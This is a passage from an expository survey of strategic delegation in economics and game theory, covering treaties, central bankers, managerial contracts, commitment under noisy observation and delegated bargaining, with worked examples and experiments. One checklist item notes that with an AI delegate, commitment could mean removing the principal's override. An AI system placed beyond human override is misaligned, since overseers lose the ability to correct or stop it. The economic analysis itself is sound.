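Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005) reached a bleaker conclusion in *International environmental agreements and strategic voting*. In the extreme case of their model, when pollution is fully global, the elected politicians ignore the environment and the treaty achieves nothing. If governments cannot negotiate and voters know it, the politicians they elect can be greener, the damage can be smaller and the median voter can be better off.

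In the numerical example, voters who expected no negotiations would have no reason to misrepresent their views, because the other country would cut 14 units whatever they did. But if extra pollution does more harm when there is already a lot of it, a country that cleans up less induces the other to clean up more. Efforts to cut emissions are then strategic substitutes that help the other side, so by the sign rule, voters gain from electing a less green politician even without a treaty. *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements* (Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard, 2011) reports that voters in Buchholz and colleagues' model elect such politicians with or without a treaty, but that the distortion is greater with one.

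The conclusion may not hold when the two countries are unequal and cannot pay each other. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* analyses this case. One country elects a government greener than its median voter and the other elects a less green one, but their treaty still cuts emissions further than no cooperation would. The outcome also depends on what the delegates can decide. Spycher and a co-author studied modest treaties, which ask less of their members to attract more of them. When delegates decided only on emissions, strategic delegation cancelled the benefit of a modest treaty. When they also decided whether to join, the principals could get the best outcome available to them.

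### The conservative central banker

A government that appoints a central banker is trying to influence the people who set wages. They agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Unexpected inflation then makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so a central bank that wants more jobs is tempted to cause it. Wage setters foresee this and ask for higher wages. The result is higher average inflation with no gain in average employment.

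Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can do better by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation compared with employment. To see why, suppose society would like employment to be 2% above its normal level. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between employment and that target. Each point of unexpected inflation raises employment by 1%. After wages are set, a shock raises or lowers employment by 2% with equal probability, and the central banker can respond. He shares society's goals except that he multiplies the inflation term by *w*. Average inflation is then 2/*w* per cent, and a fraction *w*/(1 + *w*) of each shock passes through to employment.

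| Banker's weight on inflation (*w*) | Average inflation | Employment relative to normal | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 2% | 1% above or below | 10 |
| 3 | 0.67% | 1.5% above or below | 6.9 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0% | 2% above or below | 8 |

Wage setters respond to higher expected inflation by demanding higher wages, which hurts society, so under the sign rule, the government should choose a delegate who inflates less than it would. But a banker who cares only about inflation does nothing to cushion employment against shocks. The best weight on inflation in this example is a little above 3. Rogoff found that in general the weight should be large but finite, because a conservative banker lets employment vary too much when supply shocks are large. Without shocks, the best choice would be a banker who ignored employment.

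### When the direction is unclear

Principals often do not know how a rival will react, and a wrong guess can lead them to choose a tough delegate when a soft one would be better, or the reverse. Bagwell and Wolinsky illustrated this with export subsidies, where a government is the principal and its exporting firm is the delegate. In a model by James Brander and Barbara Spencer, two firms from different countries compete on quantity in a third country. Each government subsidises its firm to make the other firm produce less, and both countries end up poorer. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman let the firms compete on price instead. The governments then tax their exporters, and both countries gain.

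Bagwell and Wolinsky described two reactions to this reversal. Sceptics conclude only that governments might have a strategic reason to tax or subsidise exports, since the theory cannot predict which. Others believe that the quantity model fits investment in capacity and the price model fits the pricing that follows. On this view, an owner might want a manager who invests aggressively but competes gently on price, which is hard to arrange if the owner can choose only the manager's general temperament.

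Whether firms set prices or quantities does not always determine whether a softer delegate is better. Bulow and colleagues showed that either kind of competition can involve strategic substitutes or complements, depending on demand. Suppose customers spend a total of 100 on a product whatever its price, and each unit costs 1 to make. If firm 1 produces 9, 16, 25, 36 or 49 units, firm 2's best response is to produce 21, 24, 25, 24 or 21 units, respectively. Output is therefore a strategic complement for firm 2 until firm 1 produces 25 units, and a strategic substitute beyond that.

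With equal costs, both firms produce 25 units. Firm 2's best response is flat at that point, so firm 1's owner gains nothing by hiring a manager who is slightly tougher or softer than she is. If firm 1's unit cost were 4 instead of 1, it would produce 4 units and firm 2 would produce 16. Firm 2 would then expand if firm 1 expanded slightly, while firm 1 would cut its output if firm 2 expanded slightly. Under the sign rule, the small firm's owner would therefore do better with a softer manager and the large firm's owner with a tougher one, even though both firms sell the same product in the same market.

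## What rivals must see and believe for delegation to work

An owner gains nothing by choosing a tough or a soft manager unless her rival reacts to the choice. Fershtman and Judd ensured this by assuming that each manager knows the other's contract before choosing output. They defended the assumption by arguing that firms seldom alter managers' contracts, that managers who compete repeatedly would eventually learn each other's incentives, and that every owner wants her manager's incentives to be known. The last argument offers limited reassurance, because an owner who wants her rival to believe that her manager is aggressive may not want him to be aggressive.

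### Secret contracts

In the worked example of the quantity market, firm 1's owner raises her profit from 400 to 450 by setting α at 0.625, because firm 2's manager sees this and cuts his output to 15 units.

If the contract is secret and firm 2's manager believes that α is 0.625, he still produces 15 units. But firm 1's owner could then earn more, 506, by giving her manager a plain profit contract, under which he would produce 22.5 units. Firm 2's manager can work this out, so he has no reason to believe that α is 0.625. The only contract he can consistently expect is the plain one, so both firms produce 20 units, as they would without delegation.

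Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, generalized the argument. He found that unobserved contracts cannot change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought that these conditions would typically fail. A contract term that deals with effort or risk may then also commit the agent as a side effect. For example, if owners in an industry have to pay sales commissions to get their managers to work, a rival can expect those managers to push sales even if it hasn't seen their contracts.

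*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a bargaining game to show that secret delegation can also work when the players move in turn. A proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and the responder $5. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself accepts $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

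The responder can instead hire an agent. A tough contract pays the agent only if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one, and a weak contract pays him for accepting either. The proposer sees that he is facing an agent but cannot see the contract. If the proposer thinks there is more than a 4/5 chance that the contract is tough, a low offer earns him less than $1 on average, so he makes the high offer.

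This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody because the proposer would assume any agent was weak. In the other, she hires a tough agent and receives the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok considered the second more reasonable because of forward induction, which means treating a player's earlier choice as evidence of what she intends. The responder could accept $1 herself for free, so she would be unlikely to pay an agent to accept it. Hiring takes time and effort, so the proposer has little reason to dismiss it as a mistake. Koçkesen and Ok extended the result to a large class of games in which the players move in turn, provided hiring is cheap enough, only one side can delegate, and nobody renegotiates the contract after play begins.

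Secrecy weakens delegation less here than in the quantity market because the tough agent never has to reject an offer. Once the proposer makes the high offer, a tough agent and a weak one would both accept it, so the responder gains nothing by secretly choosing the weak contract. The entry game is similar, since a manager who enjoys price wars costs the owner nothing while the other firm stays out. But in the quantity market, the manager with α = 0.625 has to produce the extra units, and his owner would save 56 by secretly hiring someone else. A hidden delegate is therefore more plausible when he only has to deter rivals than when he must actually act aggressively.

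In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) also found cases in which secret delegation helps, even though the principals could play the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game might be repeated, and how likely the rival is to observe the arrangement.

### Partial and noisy observation

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) works out how likely observation has to be in a small game between two firms. The leader chooses a large or an ordinary output, and the follower then gives way or stands firm. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

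| Leader's output | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 7, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Ordinary | 10, 4 | 6, 6 |

Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice with probability *p*, and knows whether she has seen it. If she expects the large output, she produces less even when she has seen nothing. The leader earns 7 by choosing the large output. If he chooses the ordinary one, he earns 6 when she sees it and 10 when she does not, an average of 10 − 4*p*. Commitment therefore holds only if *p* is at least 3/4. If *p* is 2/3 or less, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses the ordinary output and earns 6. If *p* is between 2/3 and 3/4, neither outcome is an equilibrium.

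In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) reached a more drastic conclusion about a follower who always sees something but is occasionally misled. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) give these payoffs for his case.

| Leader's output | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ordinary | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

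With perfect observation, the leader chooses the large output, the follower gives way, and the leader earns 2. Now suppose the follower's information is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that the leader has chosen the large output, she will treat any report of an ordinary output as an error and still give way. But then the leader can earn 3 by switching to the ordinary output, so this is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that nobody chooses at random, the leader chooses the ordinary output, the follower ignores what she sees, and the leader earns 1, however small the error rate.

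Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out random choices. With a 1% error rate, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader chooses the large output 99% of the time. A report of ordinary output is equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is willing either to give way or to stand firm. If she gives way after 49% of such reports, the leader earns about 1.99 from either choice, so he has no reason to change his mixture and keeps nearly all the benefit of commitment. Even with a 10% error rate, the equivalent equilibrium gives him 1.875. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, apart from special cases, games with more players also have at least one backward-reasoning outcome that approximately survives small errors.

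Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection method that picks the one close to full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag instead modelled players who learn or imitate, and in most of their models the ordinary outcome could be selected. In one class of models, it is always selected in the long run if players rarely experiment and the population is larger than one divided by the error rate (100 people for a 1% error rate). Commitment was the unique prediction only when a very large population continuously adjusted towards best responses, which Oechssler and Schlag thought required somewhat unrealistic information.

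In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had 120 students in Berlin play versions of a game like Bagwell's, with 20 leaders in each version. The students played five rounds, each against a new opponent, and mostly learned to commit.

| Error rate | Leaders choosing the large output in round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 18 | 19 |
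| 10% | 7 | 9 | 14 |

Noise discouraged commitment at first, but the effect faded with experience. Huck and Müller attributed the decline in the version without errors to boredom. The version with a 1% error rate is a mild test because only one of its 100 games produced a false report. The other noisy version produced five false reports, and its leaders still moved towards commitment.

Leaders in Huck and Müller's experiment chose output themselves, so it tests observation but not delegation. Huck and Müller chose payoffs that were unequal whether or not the leader committed, so that fairness would matter less, and followers usually gave way. In the delegation experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann, managers could see the rival's contract perfectly but still refused to make the predicted cuts in output. Together, the experiments suggest that resentment may be a bigger obstacle to strategic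 delegation than small errors in observation.

A rival may also have to spend money or effort to find out about a delegate. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe Felix Vardy's 2004 result that even a tiny cost of looking removes the value of commitment in pure strategies. A follower who is certain of the leader's choice will not pay to confirm it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to commit. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to standard games of quantity and price competition, and finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

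Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that these results matter little in practice, because people are seldom certain what others will do. In Bagwell's example with a 1% error rate, suppose that 5% of leaders are stubborn and always choose the ordinary output. If all the others choose the large output, a report of ordinary output is correct about 84% of the time, so the follower stands firm when she gets one. A leader who isn't stubborn then earns about 1.02 from the ordinary output and 1.98 from the large one, so he commits to the large one. The same holds whenever the share of stubborn leaders exceeds the error rate. Rivals usually have at least this much doubt about whom an owner will appoint and on what terms, which gives them a reason to look and to believe what they find.

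### Changing the contract after the rival has moved

Even a contract that the rival has read correctly may not last. Suppose firm 1's owner publishes a contract with α = 0.625. Firm 2's manager believes it and orders materials for 15 units, which fixes his output. Firm 1's owner now has the same temptation as an owner with a secret contract.

| What happens | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Firm 1's profit |
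|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps the contract | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 |
| Firm 1 secretly switches to α = 1 | 22.5 and 15 | 62.5 | 506 |
| Firm 2 expects the switch | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 |

The manager will agree to the change if the owner compensates him for it. Under the published contract, his goal amounts to profit plus 15 for every unit sold. Cutting output from 30 to 22.5 units lowers this total from 900 to 844. If he receives a tenth of the total as pay, he loses less than 6, which the owner can cover from her gain of 56. Since both want the change, firm 2's manager should expect it. He then produces 20 units, and firm 1's owner gains nothing from publishing her contract.

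The principal may be unable to reverse the delegation in time, like the board in Schelling's example that cannot meet for months. A delegate with strong tastes may also be too expensive to buy off. In the entry game, firm B's owner would gain 3 million if her manager accommodated an entrant instead of fighting, so she would not pay a manager who demanded 4 million to do so. But the manager's tastes do not protect the commitment if she can dismiss him.

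Private information can block a change that would benefit both sides. Suppose the owner knows that 30% of such managers would give up the fight for 1 million and 70% for 2.5 million, but she cannot tell which kind she has and can make only one offer. Offering 2.5 million always works and leaves her a gain of 0.5 million. Offering 1 million leaves her 2 million when it works, which is 30% of the time, so her average gain is 0.6 million and she makes the lower offer. An entrant then faces a 70% chance of a price war. It would earn 3 million if the manager accommodated and lose 2 million if he fought, an average loss of 0.5 million, so it stays out. If the owner knew which kind of manager she had, she would always pay him enough to give up the fight, and the entrant would come in.

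In 1988, Mathias Dewatripont wrote about contracts with third parties that withstand renegotiation. *Commitment without Reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) examines such contracts when the parties have unequal information. The protection in the example is fragile because an owner who could keep raising her offer might still reach a deal before the price war began.

Renegotiation is less damaging if it has to finish before the rival acts. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* considers owners who can revise their contracts until the terms become common knowledge, which happens before the managers choose output. The contracts keep their strategic value, but the owners can now reach many outcomes. Each owner is sure of at least the profit from ordinary strategic delegation (288 in the worked example), and together they may earn as much as a monopolist (450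 each).

### Contracts that support cooperation

Owners may be able to cooperate without renegotiation if their contracts can depend on enough of what happens in the market. Suppose each firm in the same quantity market can produce either 15 or 20 units. The table gives firm 1's profit first, then firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 makes 15 | Firm 2 makes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 makes 15 | 450, 450 | 375, 500 |
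| Firm 1 makes 20 | 500, 375 | 400, 400 |

Without delegation, the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma and both choose 20. Suppose instead that each owner pays her manager a bonus for matching the other firm's output, with a larger bonus if both produce 15. Both managers do best if both produce 15, and neither gains by changing his output alone. If firm 2's owner switches to a plain profit contract, her manager will produce 20. Firm 1's manager can anticipate this, so he also produces 20. Firm 2's profit would then fall from 450 to 400, so its owner keeps the matching contract.

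The managers in this example could still settle on both producing 20, since that also earns them a bonus. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved a stronger result in *Observable Contracts*. If the contracts are common knowledge, principals can make any Pareto optimal outcome the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. For the two owners, such outcomes include the equal split of 450 each and divisions that heavily favour one firm.

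*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes this as a partial folk theorem. Folk theorems show that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, and the best-known ones are about games that the same players repeat many times. Delegation can have a similar effect in a game played only once. Computer scientists have found much the same for programs that can read each other's code.

Contracts based on profit and sales leave the two owners worse off than if neither delegated, but richer contracts can leave them better off. An economist could therefore attribute either unusually low or unusually high profits in a market to strategic delegation. The theory makes a testable prediction only if something limits the contracts principals can write. Fershtman and Judd imposed such a limit partly because an equilibrium may not exist if owners can write any contract they like.

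### When evolution chooses the goals

Goals other than material success can also arise without a principal choosing them. Economists model this with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people act on their preferences and the preferences that bring the highest material payoff become more common. Someone who enjoys selling for its own sake, for instance, may leave more imitators or descendants than someone who cares only about profit.

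Suppose many people meet in random pairs and play the quantity game from the worked example. At first they all maximise profit and earn 400 each. A newcomer arrives who acts as if α were 0.625. If others can see this, they produce 15 units when they meet him, and he earns 450. People like him become more common, so pure profit maximisers do not last. The process can settle where everyone has an α of 0.7, the same value that results when two owners choose the goals.

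If others cannot see the newcomer's preferences, they keep producing 20 units. He produces 27.5 and earns about 344, less than the 400 that profit maximisers make, so his kind dies out. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, report that studies, including one by Dekel and colleagues in 2007, commonly find that evolution weakly favours those who maximise their material payoff when people meet at random and preferences are hidden. Other preferences can still do well if people who share them meet one another more often than they would by chance.

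People can imitate the visible signs of preferences they don't have. Ao and Wu cite Robert Frank's argument that a conscience can work as a commitment device if others can recognise people who have one. Frank saw that selfish people would then copy the outward signs. In later work, Robson and Samuelson argued that the signs evolve, so that successful ones attract mimics and stop being informative. A principal can cheat in the same way by hiring a manager with a fierce reputation and privately telling him to be mild. Ao and Wu's own model avoids the problem because the signal is a restriction on what a person's AI agent can do, so anyone who copies the signal must also accept the restriction.

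### A checklist

Strategic delegation is a plausible explanation or a sensible plan only if most of these conditions hold:

- The rival has yet to act, and its best response depends on what the delegate will do.
- The rival can observe the delegate's goals or limits, or infer them from the decision to hire him. A law can help, as a 2006 US rule on disclosing executive pay did. Secrecy matters less if the delegate only has to deter and never has to act.
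- Checking on the delegate costs the rival little, and the rival is unsure enough about him to bother.
- The principal cannot cheaply overrule, replace or buy off the delegate once the rival has acted. With an AI system, this could mean removing the principal's override.
- The rival acts in its own material interest and does not sacrifice earnings to punish an aggressive delegate.
- The predicted gain does not depend on an arbitrary limit on contracts, and it survives if the rival can appoint a delegate too.

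## Tough negotiators in bargaining

Firms in a market can act without their rivals' agreement, but a negotiation succeeds only if both sides agree. A tough delegate may therefore win better terms or lose the deal.

### Buying and selling through delegates

Suppose a buyer values a painting at 100 and its owner values it at 40. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, so these prices make up their bargaining range. Suppose also that the price is always midway between the valuations of the two people who negotiate it. If the principals negotiate for themselves, or send sincere delegates who share their valuations, the price is 70 and each side gains 30.

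The midpoint comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two negotiators' gains over what they would get without a deal. If their valuations are *b* and *s*, the product at a price *p* is (*b* − *p*)(*p* − *s*), which is largest when *p* = (*b* + *s*)/2. Only the negotiators' own valuations enter the formula, so a principal can change the price by appointing a negotiator with a different valuation.

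If the buyer sends a delegate who values the painting at 60, the price falls to 50. The buyer gains 50 and the seller 10. The seller's delegate accepts because 50 is better than no sale, and he cannot hold out for 70 against someone who would refuse any price above 60.

The buyer could do even better with a delegate who valued the painting at 40, assuming delegates with equal valuations make a deal. But the seller can choose a tough delegate too. If the buyer's delegate values the painting at 60, the seller does best with a delegate who also values it at 60, because this raises the price from 50 to 60.

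| Buyer's delegate's valuation | Seller's delegate's valuation | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 85 | 85 | 85 | 15 | 45 |
| 60 | 80 | No deal | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 100 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Each principal's best response is to match the other delegate's valuation, as long as the price leaves some gain. When both delegates value the painting at 85, for example, the buyer would lose the deal by choosing a tougher delegate and pay more by choosing a softer one. The seller would likewise lose the deal with a tougher delegate and receive less with a softer one, so neither wants to change delegates. The same is true of every price from 40 to 100.

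Failing to trade can also be an equilibrium, in which neither principal can gain by changing only their own delegate. Suppose the seller's delegate values the painting at 100 and the buyer's delegate values it at 40. The buyer can get the painting only by sending a delegate who would pay at least 100, which leaves her no gain. The seller can sell only at 40 or less, which leaves him no gain either.

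Delegation in bargaining has many equilibria, whereas the owners' best responses in the quantity market led to a single outcome. The principals have no obvious way to settle on one equilibrium. If the buyer hopes for a price of 60 and the seller for 80, they choose delegates who cannot agree, although both principals would have gained from either price.

### The risk of losing the deal

Principals may be less tough if they are unsure how their delegates will behave. *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (Burtraw, 1993) studies principals who communicate their instructions imperfectly. The delegates sometimes fail to agree, and a procedure such as arbitration then settles the dispute. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, one equilibrium stands out from the many that exist without uncertainty.

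In the sale of the painting, for example, suppose each delegate's valuation differs from the one his principal intended by a random error of up to 5 in either direction. If the principals aimed for equal valuations, they would lose half of all deals, so they leave a gap between the two. In the only equilibrium with any chance of a sale, the buyer aims for a valuation of about 74 and the seller for about 66. The price averages 70, and the talks fail about 1.4% of the time. With errors of up to 15, the principals aim for 78 and 62, and the talks fail about 10% of the time.

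The average price is 70 because the two principals then have equal amounts to lose if the deal fails. At an average price of 85, the buyer would gain 15 from a sale and the seller 45. A slightly tougher delegate would improve the price by the same amount for either of them, at the same extra risk of losing the deal. Because the buyer has less to lose, she would choose a tougher delegate and the seller would choose a softer one. The economist Eric Rasmusen used this reasoning in a model where toughness makes breakdown more likely, and found that the two sides divide the gains equally unless one has more bargaining strength.

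### What happens when talks fail

The theory of delegated bargaining grew out of work on negotiators who misrepresent their preferences. Segendorff (1998) reviewed the main results in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*. Crawford and Varian (1979) found that, under the Nash solution, each party does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other side does.

A negotiator who is cautious about risk gives up more to avoid a breakdown. Suppose a negotiator's satisfaction from a gain of *x* is *x* raised to the power *r*, where a negotiator with *r* = 1 is risk-neutral and one with a lower *r* is more cautious. If the buyer's negotiator has *r* = 0.5 and the seller's has *r* = 1, the Nash solution gives the buyer a third of the total gain of 60, so she pays 80 for the painting. With a risk-neutral negotiator, she would pay 70. A negotiator who enjoyed risk would get her an even lower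 price, so the result depends on which preferences people can plausibly claim.

Sobel (1981) extended the finding to several goods and to another standard bargaining rule, the Raiffa–Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Burtraw (1992) allowed a broader class of preferences and found several equilibria instead of one. All three models set the negotiators' payoffs to zero if talks fail. A principal can therefore change how her side values an agreement, but she cannot make failure worse for the other side by sending someone who would behave badly after talks failed.

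Jones (1989) made the same assumption in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, where two principals choose delegates to divide two private goods. Both choose someone different from themselves unless the two principals have identical tastes. Delegation may help one principal at the other's expense, but it never helps both and often hurts both.

Segendorff instead asked what happens if the delegate can decide what his side does if negotiations break down. In his model, two countries each have one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. A citizen's payoff is the total amount of the public good plus θ times the natural logarithm of her own country's private good, so a citizen with a higher θ cares more about the private good. If she chose her country's spending on her own, she would spend 1 − θ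 on the public good whatever the other country did.

Segendorff distinguishes between weak delegation, where the principal decides what to do if the delegate's talks fail, and strong delegation, where the delegate decides and the principal cannot intervene. The table gives Segendorff's results for two principals who both have θ = 0.2.

| Arrangement | Delegate's θ | Public good from each country | Each principal's payoff |
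|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | None | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate for themselves | None | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Delegates with limited authority | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Delegates with full authority | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Principals are tempted to give delegates full authority because it lets them make failed talks worse for the other side. Suppose country 1 sends a delegate with θ = 0.5 and full authority, while country 2's principal negotiates for herself. If the talks failed, country 1 would provide only 0.5 of the public good instead of 0.8. To avoid this, country 2 agrees to provide about 0.92 while country 1 provides 0.69. Country 1's principal gets 1.380, more than the 1.340 she would get by negotiating herself. Country 2's principal gets 1.099, which is less than she would have got without any talks but more than the 0.978 she would get if talks with this delegate failed.

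A delegate with a high θ is also more cautious about risk, which weakens him as Crawford and Varian described. Segendorff found that the threat to provide less of the public good outweighs this weakness. When both principals send such delegates, however, the agreement can leave both worse off than if there had been no talks. This cannot happen when delegates have limited authority, because a principal can always negotiate for herself and get at least what she would have without an agreement.

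Both principals might therefore want to limit their delegates' authority, but neither wants to do so alone. In a second essay, Segendorff let principals choose both a delegate and how much authority to give them. In equilibrium, they choose delegates with relatively little interest in the public good and give them full authority. The politicians in the climate treaty example also had full authority, since they would have decided their own countries' cuts if the talks had failed.

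The buyer in the painting example, like firm B's owner in the entry game, must be unable to overrule her delegate. Otherwise, the seller's delegate would hold out for 70. Voters who choose a leader for his toughness gain a similar advantage in an international crisis, except that a breakdown in negotiations may mean war.

Toughness can also reduce the total gain that the two sides divide. A higher price for the painting moves money from one side to the other, but a higher wage can lead a firm to employ fewer people. *Bilateral delegation in wage and employment bargaining in monopoly* (Chatterjee and Saha, 2013) finds that when both sides of a wage negotiation delegate, the total gain shrinks so much that they cannot both benefit. A party with more bargaining power may even get a smaller payoff.

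### Three ways to make a delegate tough

A principal can choose a negotiator whose tastes differ from his own, write a contract that rewards the negotiator only for a good result, or set a limit the negotiator may not exceed. *Strategic Delegation, Managerial Incentives, R&D Investments and Market Competition in Oligopoly* (Mitrokostas, 2004) describes Fershtman and Kalai's similar distinction between incentive delegation, in which the delegate pursues his own pay, and instructive delegation, in which he follows orders.

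The method matters even if the delegate's limit is the same. The table assumes that the seller's delegate is sincere and that everyone knows how the buyer's delegate will behave.

| Buyer's delegate | Price |
|---|---|
| Values the painting at 60 | 50 |
| Values money only, and receives a share of whatever he saves below 60 | 50 |
| Values the painting at 100, but may not pay more than 60 | 60 |

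The first two delegates gain very little from a price just under 60, so the seller has to offer them a lower one. The third would happily pay 70 but isn't allowed to. Under the Nash solution, he pays the highest price his instructions allow, so the buyer has to set his limit at 50 to get the painting for 50.

Instructions are also the easiest of the three to change, so the seller's delegate may ask for a new limit instead of lowering his price. A principal can also send an envoy who lacks the information to respond to a threat, but that works through a different mechanism.

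*Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* examines contracts for a seller's delegate who may also shirk or know things that the seller does not. It shows that a linear contract, in which pay rises at a constant rate with the price, is best if the contract does not affect the buyer's behaviour. If it does, the seller can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying a commission on anything above it.

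Such a contract may be profitable even if it loses many sales. Suppose the buyer is equally likely to value the painting at 100 or 50, and both negotiators learn the value before they start bargaining. The commission is 10% of the amount above the minimum.

| Seller's contract | Price if the buyer's valuation is 100 | Price if it is 50 | Seller's average gain after commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere delegate, no commission | 70 | 45 | 17.5 |
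| Minimum price of 50 | 75 | 50 | 21.25 |
| Minimum price of 90 | 95 | No deal | 27.25 |

The seller does best with the minimum of 90, although half of the possible sales then fail. The size of the commission does not affect the price, because the Nash solution is the same whether the delegate keeps a tenth or half of the amount above the minimum. The commission only affects how much of that amount the seller gives away.

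A principal can also pay her delegate for failing to reach a deal. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, considers contracts that give the delegate a percentage of the result if he reaches an agreement and a bonus if he does not. The best contract combines a small percentage with a high bonus and does not depend on the delegate's bargaining skill.

Suppose the buyer promises her delegate 2% of her gain from a deal, or a payment of 1 if there is no deal. He will then refuse any deal that gives her a gain of less than 50, since 2% of 50 is 1. He therefore bargains as if the painting were worth 50, buys it for 45 and receives 1.1. If she promised him 10% instead, she would need to offer a no-deal payment of 5 to make him equally tough, and he would receive 5.5. She makes the no-deal payment only if the talks fail, but they will fail if the seller has made his own delegate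 just as tough.

A tougher mandate does not always bring better terms when negotiators have private information. In *Strategic union delegation and strike activity*, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch compare union delegates who care only about wages, such as senior members, with delegates who care about the union's total gain from employment. The wage-only delegates do not necessarily win higher wages than the others, even when there is very little private information.

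### Delegates in the ultimatum game

Experiments on delegated bargaining have often used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game was a version with only two possible offers. In theory, the proposer should offer almost nothing, but responders often reject low offers, and many proposers offer close to half.

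On the standard theory, a delegate should be useful only to the responder, because the proposer can already take almost everything without one.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, found that proposers gained a larger share by using delegates, whether delegation was required or optional. Fershtman (2007), in *Delegated Trust*, later suggested two reasons. Responders may accept a low offer more readily from a third party than from the person who profits from it. They may also be reluctant to punish the proposer by rejecting the offer, because that would punish the delegate too. If responders behave this way, a proposer benefits from paying her delegate to make tough offers.

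The effect of delegation on the responder depended on whether the proposer could see the delegate's contract. Fershtman and Gneezy found that when the contract was hidden, delegation reduced the responder's share, because proposers thought her delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Fershtman later wrote that using a delegate gives the responder a strategic advantage. This must refer to contracts the proposer could see, since hidden ones reduced her share.

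Suppose the players are dividing 100 and an angry responder would reject anything below 30, so the proposer offers her 30. If she sends a delegate whose contract is secret, the proposer may reason that the delegate has no cause for anger and will accept 10. If the proposer can see that the delegate earns nothing unless he secures at least 70, the responder gets 70. Delegates on either side make low offers easier to accept by removing some of the anger. This helps the proposer and hurts the responder, unless the proposer can see that the responder's delegate has a financial reason to refuse low offers.

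Mitrokostas offers a somewhat different explanation, that a third player makes the game seem more competitive and brings behaviour closer to the theory. That would also favour proposers, because in theory they get nearly everything.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that a proposer should take a responder's hiring an agent as a sign of toughness. The result for hidden contracts does not fit this argument, but the argument applies only to responders who choose to hire one. The proposers in the experiment also seem to have thought more about the agent's feelings than about the responder's plan.

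Fershtman's own experiment supports the idea that a delegate without a stake fights less hard for his principal's money. Economics students at Tel Aviv University played a trust game in which a sender with 100 points could transfer some to a receiver. The experimenter tripled the transfer, and either the receiver or the receiver's agent decided how much to send back. Agents earned 100 points whatever they decided.

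| Who decided how much to return | Groups | Average transfer by the sender | Average share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver | 10 | 51.0 | 25% |
| A neutral agent | 15 | 64.0 | 56% |
| The receiver's agent, with the fee taken from her points | 23 | 56.1 | 42% |
| The receiver's agent, with a separate fee | 15 | 62.3 | 35% |

Neutral agents returned significantly more points than receivers who decided for themselves. Even agents called the "receiver's agent" returned a larger share on average. This gave senders a reason to transfer more, but the difference between 51 and 64 points was not statistically significant. The groups were small. Agents in real negotiations usually have some financial reason to protect their principals, so the results are most relevant to delegates paid a flat fee.

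People may also be reluctant to use commitment as aggressively as theory recommends. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let responders commit to rejecting certain proposals before bargaining began. When only the responder could commit, she had the same incentives as a proposer in the ultimatum game, since the other side had to meet her terms or get nothing. Responders used the opportunity, but their demands were less aggressive than ordinary proposers' offers. They committed themselves directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether using a delegate would have made them bolder.

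### More breakdowns with agents

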